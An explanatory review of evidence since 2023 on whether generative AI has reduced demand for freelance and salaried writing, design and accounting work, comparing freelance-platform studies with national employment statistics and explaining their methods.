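# Is Generative AI Reducing Demand for Writing, Design and Accounting Work? The Evidence Since 2023

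## What counts as lower demand, and the three main views

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a written request. Image generators came first, with OpenAI announcing DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion following that summer. ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to the technology, came out on November 30, 2022. Writing, graphic design and bookkeeping looked like early candidates for replacement because people in these fields deliver their work as files, and computers can now make similar files cheaply. Since 2023, economists have been trying to find out whether clients and employers are buying less of this work from people.

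Their answers conflict, partly because they use one word, demand, for several different quantities.

### What can fall, and who would notice

A retailer that starts writing its product descriptions with a chatbot might reduce its demand for writers in several ways. It might advertise fewer writing jobs, sign fewer contracts with freelancers, buy fewer hours from the same freelancers, or pay them less per piece. If it has writers on staff, it might not replace the next one who leaves, which lowers hiring, or it might lay somebody off, which lowers the number employed. A study that measures only one of these changes can easily miss the others. Hiring can stop while the number employed barely moves, because in most months most people stay in their jobs. Job postings only record intentions. A client may post a job and hire nobody, or post once and then send work to the same writer for three years.

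Lost demand is hardest to measure among freelancers. In the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, a freelance copywriter who has lost half her clients still counts as employed if she did some paid work in the survey week. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a yearly survey of employers, leaves her out, as do payroll data, which come from employers' own pay records. Her loss would show up on a freelance platform such as Upwork, where clients post short jobs and independent workers bid for them, but only if she finds her clients there.

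| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CPS (monthly) | People in and out of work, by occupation and age, including the self-employed | Narrow occupations and age groups, for which the sample is too small; lost clients, if some work remains |
| OEWS (yearly) | Jobs and pay by detailed occupation | Freelancers; anything that happens within the year |
| Current Employment Statistics (monthly) | Jobs and average hourly pay by industry | Occupation and age; freelancers |
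| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (monthly) | Openings, hires and departures by industry | Occupation |
| State wage records, linked by the Census Bureau (quarterly) | One worker's earnings from job to job | Occupation; freelancers; the latest four to six months |
| Private payroll data (monthly) | Individual employees by occupation and age | Freelancers; firms that use another payroll provider |
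| Online job postings (daily) | Advertised vacancies and advertised pay | Jobs filled by referral; whether anyone got the job |
| Tax filings for contractors (yearly) | Freelancers' reported income | The latest year or more |
| Freelance platforms (continuous) | Postings and contracts by type of job, often with pay | Salaried staff; freelance work arranged elsewhere |

Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, reviewed the federal data sources and concluded that they cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the US labor market. Most of them don't record hours worked, so a drop in someone's earnings could mean a lower rate or fewer hours. Job postings are also flawed, since a 2024 analysis that Beech cites found that 18 to 22 percent of online listings were "ghost jobs" that the company never meant to fill.

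The private payroll data come mostly from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP's monthly records of individual employees, which allow a breakdown by age and occupation that the CPS sample is too small to support. They found that employers mainly changed how many people they employed and changed pay much less, so a study of wages alone would have missed most of the adjustment.

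Payroll data can understate or overstate a fall in demand for writing because they leave out freelancers. They could miss a collapse in freelance writing entirely. If a firm dismisses a staff writer and then buys the same articles from her as a contractor, the data show a job loss even though she is still writing.

### Why faster work need not mean less work

Experiments regularly find that AI speeds people up. That alone doesn't settle how much work is left for them, because

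paid human hours = hours per article × number of articles ordered from people.

Suppose a writer needs four hours per article and clients order 100 articles, for a total of 400 hours. If AI cuts the time per article to two hours, orders must double to keep the total at 400. If orders rise by only half, to 150, total hours fall 25 percent to 300, while a tripling of orders raises them 50 percent to 600.

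Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by one percent. If the price of an article falls in proportion to the hours it takes, and the elasticity is a constant *e*, then halving the hours per article multiplies total hours by 2 to the power (*e* − 1). The elasticity is about 0.58 if orders rise by half and about 1.58 if they triple. When it is above 1, lower prices increase the total hours of work for writers.

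del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence, make this response one of the main things on which the effect of a technology on jobs depends. They add that the extra spending may turn up in some other sector, which is good for total employment and no help to the writer. Much depends on what is for sale, too. A company may well want three times as many product descriptions once they are cheap. It files one annual tax return at any price (though it might spend the savings on more advice from its accountant).

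The arithmetic also holds only if the extra orders go to writers. Suppose the number of articles triples to 300, but clients produce half of them themselves with a chatbot. Writers then get 150 orders at two hours each, so their hours are again down 25 percent, even though three times as many articles are being produced.

Pay can change separately from hours. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, wages in an occupation tend to rise when AI takes over the parts that need little expertise and demand for the specialists grows, and to fall when AI lets people without the expertise do the expert part. The first case would include an accountant who no longer keys in receipts, and the second an illustrator who now competes with people who cannot draw.

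### Exposure scores

To attribute a fall in writing jobs to AI, a researcher has to distinguish the workers AI could have affected from those it could not. Most studies do this by sorting occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for. Adoption, meaning a firm's or worker's actual use of AI, would be the more natural measure, but as Beech points out, nobody has linked the Census Bureau's surveys of firms' AI use to records of their workers' jobs and pay.

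In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) built one of the scores that later research uses most. They started from O\*NET, a federal database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and, separately, OpenAI's model GPT-4 judged whether access to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) would cut the time each task takes by at least half without loss of quality. They separately labeled tasks that would speed up that much only with extra software built around the model. Each occupation has three scores, which give these extra-software tasks no weight, half weight or full weight. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks, three that the model alone would speed up and four that need the extra software, would score 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

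That choice of weight greatly changes the result. By the human ratings, 3 percent of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed to the language model alone. If the surrounding software and other generative models are counted, up to 49 percent have half or more of their tasks exposed. The scores also don't distinguish between AI that does a task in place of a person (automating use) and AI that helps a person who still does it (complementary use). Eloundou and colleagues offered exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, in either direction.

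Newer measures start from what people ask AI to do. Researchers at Anthropic match work-related requests to its model Claude with O\*NET tasks, keep only tasks that AI could speed up according to the Eloundou ratings, and give more weight to uses that automate the task. Microsoft's researchers use a similar method for Copilot and also account for how often it succeeds. The resulting scores look much lower than the theoretical ones. In Anthropic's ranking, as CBS News printed it, information security analysts ranked ninth at 49 percent, so at most eight occupations scored above 50 percent.

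Neither company can see who is typing, so when a shop owner has Claude write a product description, it counts toward copywriters' exposure score even if no copywriter was involved. That is arguably useful for studying replacement, but it makes the score a poor guide to how much copywriters themselves use AI.

On August 27, 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined both kinds of measure in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which draw on three theoretical scores, including Eloundou's, and the two measures of observed use. BLS converted each measure to a percentile rank, took the median rank within each kind, and used a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. According to the trade publication TechInformed, 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, were in the top category. BLS warns that each category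 shows exposure relative to other occupations and does not forecast job losses. Customer service representatives and web developers both rank very high, for example, but BLS expects employment through 2035 to fall 5 percent for the representatives and grow almost 4 percent for the developers.

Writers score high on these measures, which mostly rate what AI can do with language. Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs requiring more writing are more exposed.

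Designers are harder to assess because most of the five sources behind the BLS categories ignore image and video generation, and the three theoretical ones assume AI no better than that of mid-2023. An illustrator's score may therefore reflect tasks such as writing emails more than making pictures. The measures cover web design better. A Chicago Fed presentation gives web developers and digital interface designers an AI applicability score of 35 percent, against an average of 28 percent for the 19 occupations it lists in the same table.

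Bookkeeping and accounting need to be considered separately because the official classification treats bookkeepers as clerks and accountants as professionals. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports that several clerical and office occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use, so bookkeepers' ranking can depend heavily on which measure is used. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that the office and administrative group, which includes bookkeepers, will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4 percent, by 2035, partly because of automation, including AI. The projections assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, which looks doubtful. The investment firm Apollo's *Impact of AI on U.S. Labor Market* (2026) compares published estimates for accountants and for writers and authors, among others, and finds that studies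 disagree more about occupations with higher average exposure.

Because of this instability, Yin argues in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* that researchers should publish a range of estimates instead of a single number. Some already check their results against several measures. In *AI and Jobs* (2025), a study for the Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their analysis of US employment with five exposure measures and found similar results with all five. Such a result probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one score, but using five scores wouldn't correct a weakness they all had, such as overlooking images.

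### Comparing two groups over time

With occupations sorted, the usual next step is difference-in-differences: a comparison of the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected group over the same period. Say that a freelance platform carries 100 writing postings a week before ChatGPT and 70 a year later. Over the same year, postings for manual work go from 100 to 90. Something other than AI has presumably shrunk the whole site by a tenth, so writing "should" have fallen to 90. It fell to 70, and 70 is 22 percent less than 90. Studies that work in logarithms report the same result as a coefficient of about −0.25. (In raw postings the gap is 20, which is why two accounts of one study can seem to differ by a couple of points.)

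The 22 percent measures AI's effect only if writing postings would have fallen to 90, as manual postings did, had ChatGPT never appeared. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups moved together before ChatGPT's release. If a gap was already opening, they call it a pre-trend. Suppose writing postings had fallen from 110 to 100 in the year before the release while manual postings stayed level. Another year of decline at the same rate would have lowered writing postings by 9 percent relative to manual ones without AI, leaving a fall of about 14 percent for AI to explain. Even if the two groups had moved together beforehand, another shock could have arrived at the same time as ChatGPT and reduced writing postings more than manual ones.

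The method also requires that AI not affect the comparison group, but it can if clients switch their spending. Suppose 10 of the 90 manual postings came from clients who stopped paying writers and spent the money on manual jobs. Without AI, manual postings would have dropped to 80, and the method assumes writing postings would have done the same. AI's true effect on writing is then a fall from 80 to 70, or 12.5 percent, while the study reports 22 percent. If AI instead reduces manual work too, the study understates the effect. For example, if there would have been 95 manual postings without AI, the true fall in writing would be 26 percent.

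The starting date for measuring AI's effect depends on the type of work. The natural choice is the spring or summer of 2022 for illustration and November 2022 for writing, but no single launch marks the start for bookkeeping. The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates in March 2022, close enough to both dates that the effects of higher rates are hard to separate from those of AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, deliberately left the starting date open. They compared recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees, so that a peculiarity of one comparison group would not decide the result.

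### Three views

The three views below are about what has happened so far, so they exclude forecasts. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

The view that AI has already replaced paid work comes mainly from researchers who study freelance platforms. Clients on these platforms can stop buying overnight, without notice or severance pay, so a drop in demand should show up early. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, summarizing this research, report that demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent.

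Others, including Eckhardt and Goldschlag, argue that overall employment has held up. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale report that the mix of occupations was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal reach a similar conclusion in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). They report that since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. However, they acknowledge that AI may be partly why new graduates are struggling.

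The third view is that the loss falls on people entering exposed occupations. Its best-known proponents, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, estimated in November 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent in relative terms. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, the gap had grown to 19 percent. They see no general loss of jobs to AI, so they also accept much of the second view. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also found that among new graduates from the most exposed college majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

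Fairlie and Wu, by contrast, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The findings may conflict partly because the studies use different measures. A graduate who wanted a job in advertising but took one in a shop earns less but is not unemployed.

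## The view that AI has replaced paid work: studies of freelance platforms

If AI replaces paid work, freelance platforms should be among the first places to lose it. A shop owner who buys product descriptions on Upwork decides each time whether to hire someone, and she can try ChatGPT before posting the job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a study of Upwork, describes the same shortcut for blog posts and marketing copy. The shop owner also doesn't need much expertise to judge whether ChatGPT's descriptions are good enough to use.

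An employer with writers on staff can't adjust as quickly as one that hires freelancers. According to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, employment contracts are rigid, and a salaried job combines many tasks, such as answering emails, attending meetings and dealing with clients. AI can do only some of them. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft half its articles may well keep its writer, in which case employment statistics don't change.

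If this reasoning is right, the shortest jobs should also disappear fastest on the platforms themselves.

### What clients stopped posting

In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) collected about 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed global platform. They grouped the postings by the skills clients asked for, then compared an "automation-prone" group (writing, engineering, and software and web development) with a "manual-intensive" group (data entry, audio services and video services). People also do the manual-intensive work at a computer, but the matching occupations score lower on exposure to language models. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, automation-prone postings fell 21 percent relative to manual-intensive ones.

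That 21 percent is an average of three quite different results. In a February 2024 draft of the paper, relative to postings for manual work, postings fell 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software and web development, and 10 percent for engineering. Three other statistical methods gave falls of between 21 and 32 percent for writing. Demirci and colleagues also measured how often people searched Google for ChatGPT together with each kind of work. Postings fell most where those searches rose most, and writing had both the largest fall in postings and the largest rise in searches, as one would expect if clients were trying ChatGPT themselves.

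Postings fell in every category in this comparison, including the manual ones, so the platform may simply have been losing business. However, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, found a similar drop on a platform that was growing. They divided more than 3 million postings, the last of them from September 2023, into 116 clusters of related skills. They labeled a cluster substitutable if someone without expertise could use the ChatGPT of November 2022 to produce work of similar quality. These 12 clusters were mostly writing and translation. They labeled another 59 complementary because the work still needed an expert, but ChatGPT would let the expert do it in half the time or less. The remaining 45 clusters, which they considered unaffected, served as the comparison group. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate initial labels and changed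 those they disagreed with.

After ChatGPT's release, postings for unaffected skills rose 17 percent while postings for substitutable skills fell about 11 percent, a fall of 24 percent relative to unaffected skills. Teutloff and colleagues report a 7 percent fall in substitutable postings, but they added the percentage changes when they should have compounded them. Postings for complementary skills as a whole did not change significantly.

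Substitutable postings fell most among the shortest jobs. Relative to unaffected postings, they fell 25 percent among jobs that clients expected to last up to three weeks, 13 percent among jobs of three to nine weeks, 11 percent among jobs of nine to eighteen weeks, and 6 percent among longer jobs. Only the 25 percent estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error are wide, so the true difference between short and long jobs could be much smaller.

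Postings fell much more for some kinds of writing than for others. Those for "About us" pages fell 59 percent and those for real-estate writing 52 percent. Blog writing, the largest of the affected clusters, fell 20 percent, and translation between Western European languages fell 23 percent. Fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos did not fall significantly. Estimates for individual clusters are less reliable than the average, since some clusters were already rising or falling before ChatGPT, and Teutloff and colleagues advise readers to look mainly at the extremes. The range of 20 to 50 percent that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues quote in their review comes from this study, which del Rio-Chanona also co-wrote. That range is the spread across kinds of writing and translation, and the average is close to its lower end.

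Freelancers who still wanted this work had to compete harder for it. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used every posting, bid and completed transaction on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. In the parts of the market most exposed to language models, jobs and bidders both declined, but jobs declined more, so each job drew more bids. Teutloff and colleagues likewise found about 22 percent more applicants per posting for substitutable skills than expected from the comparison group.

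The evidence on pay is less clear. Clients who kept posting automation-prone jobs on the platform Demirci studied raised their maximum budgets by about 6 percent relative to manual jobs, but they also asked for more skills per job. They may have been doing the simple pieces themselves and paying for the difficult ones. Teutloff and colleagues estimated that budgets for substitutable work fell by 12 percent, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

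Translators seem to have lost both work and pay. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) compares them with web developers on an online platform. According to Teutloff and colleagues' summary, translators found fewer opportunities and lower pay, while web developers, whom AI can help, may have earned more. Translation is an awkward test of ChatGPT, though, because Google Translate had already been available for years. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study for that reason.

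Raw counts of job postings also show a decline in writing work. Henley Wing Chiu, a researcher at the hiring-data website Bloomberry, compared postings in the 12 most popular job categories on Upwork in the 30 days before ChatGPT's release with those in February 2024. Entrepreneur reported that most categories grew, while writing, translation and customer service declined the most. Writing fell by about a third, while design and accounting rose. Chiu's numbers have no comparison group and compare a month in autumn with one in winter, so they are a poor guide to how much of the change AI caused. They do show that writing postings fell in absolute terms, not only relative to faster-growing categories.

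### What freelancers lost

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, measured the work freelancers sold rather than the jobs clients posted. They tracked about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 using their public profiles, which included their job histories. They compared freelancers who offered writing, proofreading or copyediting with freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected less.

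After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell 2 percent and their monthly earnings fell 5.2 percent relative to the other freelancers. Hui and colleagues' August 2023 draft, which covered 92,547 freelancers, gave the same two figures. The declines remained, and were often larger, when they matched writers with other freelancers who had similar records, or compared writers with themselves in the same months a year earlier.

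They then repeated the exercise for image generators, using freelancers who sold design, image editing and art, and starting from April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Jobs fell 2.1 percent and earnings 5.2 percent, almost exactly as for the writers. This is valuable support for the view that AI has replaced paid work, because two drops, at different dates and among people who do different work, are less likely to be a coincidence than one.

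### Why 2 percent and 21 percent can both be right

Hui and colleagues reported an effect a tenth the size of the one Demirci and colleagues reported, but much of the difference comes from how the two studies calculated their figures.

Freelancers in the Upwork writing sample, which includes the comparison group, found work in 18 percent of months and averaged 0.35 new jobs and $181 a month. Most monthly job counts are therefore zero. Economists normally take logarithms to estimate a percentage effect, but zero has no logarithm. Hui and colleagues instead used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and like the number itself close to zero. With this many zeros, a coefficient of −0.020 does not mean 2 percent fewer jobs.

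Their other estimates give a better idea of the size. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues put at about 10 percent of its earlier level. Writers who did find work started about 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together,

0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86,

so the writers started roughly 14 percent fewer jobs. If their earlier chance of finding work was 18 percent, the average for the whole sample, the answer is nearer 11 percent. Either figure is much closer to the estimates from postings.

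The earnings estimate has the same problem, and it even depends on the unit of currency. Going from no income to some income counts as a larger change on this scale when income is measured in cents. If Hui and colleagues had recorded earnings in cents instead of dollars, the same data would have shown a fall of about 11 percent rather than 5 percent.

Hui and colleagues collected their profiles in April 2023, so their sample also leaves out freelancers who had closed their accounts by then, along with the jobs those people lost. Suppose 100 writers each have one job a month. After ChatGPT's release, the total falls to 79 jobs and 20 writers close their accounts. A study of the 80 who remain would show their jobs falling from 80 to 79, or about 1 percent, even though jobs across the whole site fell 21 percent.

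A drop in postings can exaggerate the loss of paid work, because most postings don't lead to a hire. Demirci and colleagues saw as few as 25 percent of postings end with a client choosing a freelancer. At that rate, 100 writing postings produce 25 jobs. If the 21 postings that disappear all come from casual clients who would never have hired anyone, 25 jobs remain. That is an extreme case, but casual clients do seem the most likely to be satisfied with a free chatbot.

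The comparison groups also differ. Hui and colleagues compared writers with people in many other occupations, including programmers, whom ChatGPT may have harmed too, so they regard their estimates as a lower bound. A fall of 10 to 30 percent in freelance writing during 2023 fits both kinds of data.

### Why the results for design disagree

The studies agree about writing much better than they do about images.

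| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Writing | Image work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Postings, to July 2023 | Data entry, audio, video | −30% | −17% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Postings, to September 2023 | Skills that ChatGPT could barely help with | −24%, including translation | Mostly in the comparison group |
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs started by freelancers | Freelancers in less affected occupations | −2% as published; about −11% to −14% recalculated | −2% as published; about −7% recalculated |
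| Bloomberry | Postings before ChatGPT and in February 2024 | Nothing | About −33% | Up |

Some of these results don't really conflict, because the researchers asked different questions. Teutloff and colleagues studied ChatGPT, which could not make pictures in November 2022, so they put most graphic design among the unaffected skills. Liu and colleagues also sorted work by its exposure to language models, so their main comparison doesn't test the effect of image generators. Design postings can also rise in number while falling relative to other work. If they grew 8 percent on a platform where other work grew 17 percent, they would have fallen by about 8 percent relative to that work.

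The 17 percent decline found by Demirci and colleagues is the largest estimate for image work. They set the starting date at July 20, 2022, when the public could first use Midjourney, and compared graphic design and 3D modeling with the same three manual categories. Graphic design alone fell 18 percent, but the design share of all postings on the platform rose from 22.2 percent before that date to 24.3 percent after it.

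Both can be true because the study averaged the logarithm of each category's weekly postings in each country, giving every country equal weight. A country where clients posted a dozen design jobs a week had as much influence as one where they posted thousands. Pooling the countries makes more sense for measuring total demand. In the pooled data, the three manual categories together grew from 12.2 to 13.5 percent of postings, a gain of 11 percent, while design gained 10 percent. Design therefore lost only about 1 percent relative to manual work. If data entry, audio and video each get equal weight, as in the original method, the loss is about 7 percent.

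The decline in writing holds up under the same analysis. Writing's share of postings fell from 10.0 to 7.9 percent after ChatGPT's release while the share of manual work rose, so writing fell 29 percent relative to manual work.

Recalculating Hui's design estimate in the same way as the writing estimate gives a fall of between 7 and 8 percent in the number of jobs. The chance of starting a job fell by 1.4 percentage points, from something like 24 percent, and designers who found work started 1.8 percent fewer jobs. The results from the two platforms may therefore be closer than they appear in the published numbers. The dating is a weak point, however, because Hui and colleagues count the months from April 2022, while Demirci and colleagues date DALL-E 2's public release to September, so few clients could have replaced a designer with it in May.

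Image generators probably reduced freelance designers' work in the first year, though by less than ChatGPT reduced writers' work. The effect may also have varied among designers. Teutloff and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan of designers on a crowdsourcing platform. When image-generating AI threatened their work, the less capable designers left, and the more capable ones moved to complex projects where they didn't compete directly with the software.

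Accounting barely features in this research. Demirci and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because some of the jobs require a license, such as a certified public accountant's. It was also a small category, with 10,308 postings in two years, or 0.7 percent of the total. They did test it in a group with legal work, statistics, social media marketing and search engine optimization. Postings in that group followed almost exactly the same trend as those for manual work, so the study found no effect for the five fields combined, but a gain in another field could have offset a loss in accounting. Still, given this result and Bloomberry's rising count, the platform studies show no sign that AI replaced freelance accountants in this period.

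### High earners were not safe

Hui and colleagues found no clear protection for better freelancers on any of several measures of quality, and on some measures the most successful freelancers lost more. The best freelancers might have been expected to lose less, since a client who wants excellent writing has less reason to settle for a chatbot.

Writers who had earned ten times as much as others on Upwork before ChatGPT's release saw their jobs fall by about 1 percentage point more afterward, and their monthly earnings by about 4 points more. For designers, the extra losses were about 2.5 and 8 points. (Hui and colleagues' estimates are in logarithmic units, so an extra 0.5 percent fall in writers' jobs goes with past earnings about 2.7 times as high, not 1 percent higher as they state.) Writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge also lost more than those without it, by 2.4 points in jobs and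 8.7 in earnings, but the badge made no significant difference among designers.

Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers may have used AI more and so narrowed the gap in quality with stronger ones. They also note that the stronger freelancers charged more and didn't cut their prices much when AI became a cheap alternative.

Another possible explanation is that busy writers have more work to lose. Suppose every writer loses a tenth of her jobs. Someone who used to start two jobs a month loses 0.2 jobs a month, and someone who started one every five months loses 0.02. Because the inverse hyperbolic sine barely changes small numbers, the first writer will appear harder hit although both lost the same proportion. Hui and colleagues could also see the badge only as it stood in April 2023, by which time some writers might have gained or lost one.

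The postings that Teutloff and colleagues studied are consistent with losses at every level of experience. Clients on that platform state how experienced a freelancer they want. For substitutable skills, postings fell 17 percent for novices, 24 percent for intermediate freelancers and 26 percent for veterans, but the differences between these declines were not statistically significant. For complementary skills, only postings for novices fell significantly, by 15 percent. A good reputation evidently didn't protect freelance writers, though it is harder to establish whether it made their losses worse.

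### Other explanations for the fall

Clients may have shifted their spending to another category rather than cut it. On the platform Demirci and colleagues studied, video, one of the comparison categories, rose from 2.9 to 3.9 percent of postings while writing declined, so some companies may have spent their blog budgets on short videos. They seem less likely to have moved that money to data entry. Compared with data entry alone, writing still fell, by about 22 percent rather than 30. Demirci and colleagues also compared automation-prone work with jobs that require a freelancer to be physically present and found a 31 percent decline, but those local jobs made up only 1 percent of their sample.

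The same worry applies to Teutloff's 24 percent, but here we can calculate how much it could matter. If all of the 17 percent growth in postings for unaffected skills came from clients who had stopped buying text, those postings would have stayed flat without AI. Even then, substitutable postings still fell by 11 percent.

Online freelancing may also have been slowing after the pandemic, and clients might cut writing first. Demirci and colleagues tested for this by treating November 2021 as ChatGPT's launch date, and found a relative fall of about 7 percent in automation-prone postings. That fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it is a third of their headline result, and a test with only six job categories could easily miss a real pre-trend. Hui's comparison with the previous year helps account for seasonal swings but not a slump. Teutloff's platform provides better evidence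 against this explanation, because business there was growing and a placebo launch date of May 2022 produced no effect.

Workers leaving the platforms can't directly explain the fall in postings, because clients write the postings. Applicants didn't become scarce either. On the platform Teutloff studied, the total number of applicants for substitutable work did not change significantly relative to the comparison group. Departures matter more for Hui's estimates, which are probably too small as a result.

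Some writers stayed on the platforms but changed fields. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers on the platform they studied shifted toward programming, which ChatGPT had made easier to enter and which paid an average of $345 a job, against $239 for other work. *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, another platform study, also found that freelancers exposed to AI left their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts. Highly skilled freelancers led the shift in Liu's data but were less likely to switch fields in the other study. A copywriter who had become a programmer by April 2023 would count as a programmer in Hui's data, even for the months when she was writing copy. Such moves reduce the harm to the freelancer but don't restore demand for copywriting.

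The hardest objection to answer is that the studies end so soon after ChatGPT's release. Hui and colleagues had five months of data after the release, Demirci and colleagues eight, Liu and colleagues nine, and Teutloff and colleagues about ten. Clients who tried ChatGPT in its first spring may have disliked the results and gone back to their writers, or they may have needed another year to work out how to use it. There are some hints of the second. Writers' losses on Upwork were still growing in April 2023. On the platform Demirci and colleagues studied, the estimated fall in image work grew from 13 percent by November 2022 to 17 percent by the following July, although ChatGPT was also released between those dates. Only data from after 2023 can show whether these losses lasted.

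## The view that employment has held up: national job statistics

National job statistics run well past 2023 and include the salaried staff that freelance platforms leave out. If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, occupations exposed to it should be shrinking relative to others, or their workers should be unemployed more often. Most economists who have looked for these signs have found no clear evidence of either.

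Employers have had the chance to replace people with AI. In their SIEPR brief, Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal cite a nationally representative survey in which more than 40 percent of employed respondents used AI at work. If hardly anyone had the technology, the absence of job losses would be much weaker evidence that AI has not reduced employment.

### The mix of occupations

The best-known tracker comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues used the CPS to calculate how far the mix of occupations had moved since ChatGPT's release. Their measure, a dissimilarity index, in its usual form adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment and halves the total:

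D = ½ × Σ |occupation's share now − its share at the start|

Suppose that 50 of every 100 workers have office jobs, 30 work in shops and 20 work in construction. A few years later the numbers are 45, 30 and 25. The changes add up to 10 points, and D is half of that, or 5 percent. Five workers in 100 would therefore have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. The total is halved because it counts each of those workers twice, once in the occupation that shrank and once in the one that grew.

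Gimbel and colleagues compared the index with its path after earlier technologies such as the personal computer and the internet. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reported that the job mix was changing only slightly faster than in the past, and that the faster change began before AI was in wide use at work. Writing for Brookings, the researchers add that the share of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI held steady over the first 33 months, to August 2025, and that they saw no sign that AI had affected the kinds of jobs unemployed people had left.

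The Budget Lab has since repeated the analysis with newer data and reached the same conclusion. *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*, a news summary from Particle.news, reports that data through March 2026 showed no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Lab's October 14 update again showed no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment.

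A raw comparison could still hide losses if exposed occupations would otherwise have grown faster than the rest. The two groups do differ, and in Anthropic's data people in the most exposed jobs tend to be older, better educated and better paid. A 2026 follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn accounted for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations and still found no relationship between exposure and overall employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

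The commentator Dave Friedman objects that tools like the dissimilarity index can't measure how AI has changed work. He has a point, since the index only measures shifts between occupations. A copywriter who now spends her days correcting a chatbot's drafts for less money still counts as a writer in the CPS.

ADP's payroll data, which cover far more workers, do show a gap. The Stanford lab follows 25,000 firms that stayed in the data for the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, these firms employed 4.6 million workers whose occupations are known. Since then, employment has grown 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed fifth. By April 2026, employment in the most exposed occupations was about 3 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed.

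The Stanford researchers call that difference modest, and both groups are growing. The comparison also relies on a small group of workers, because the least exposed fifth of occupations accounts for only 6.4 percent of employment in these firms. A fixed sample of firms also excludes a content agency that closed in 2024, or a start-up that opened that year and never hired a writer.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

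In their EIG report, Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the CPS to compare unemployment among workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate for the most exposed fifth of workers rose by 0.30 percentage points. It rose more for less exposed workers, as Kolko notes in his Brookings review of the research.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag's preferred exposure score, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, dates from 2021 and links kinds of AI, such as image recognition, to the abilities each occupation requires. The economics blogger Noah Smith looked at the results for all five scores in *AI and jobs, again*. Three, including the preferred one, showed no detectable difference in unemployment between more and less exposed workers, and the other two showed a small difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

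In the SIEPR brief, which extends the same calculation into 2026, unemployment still rose slightly less for the most exposed fifth of workers than for the least exposed. Mahoney and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the labor market is weakening for everyone. If the most exposed workers' unemployment rate had risen 0.30 percentage points by early 2025 and 0.77 by 2026, more than half of the rise came in the last year or so, which is less reassuring. AI was much more capable by then, but a general slowdown in hiring would produce the same pattern.

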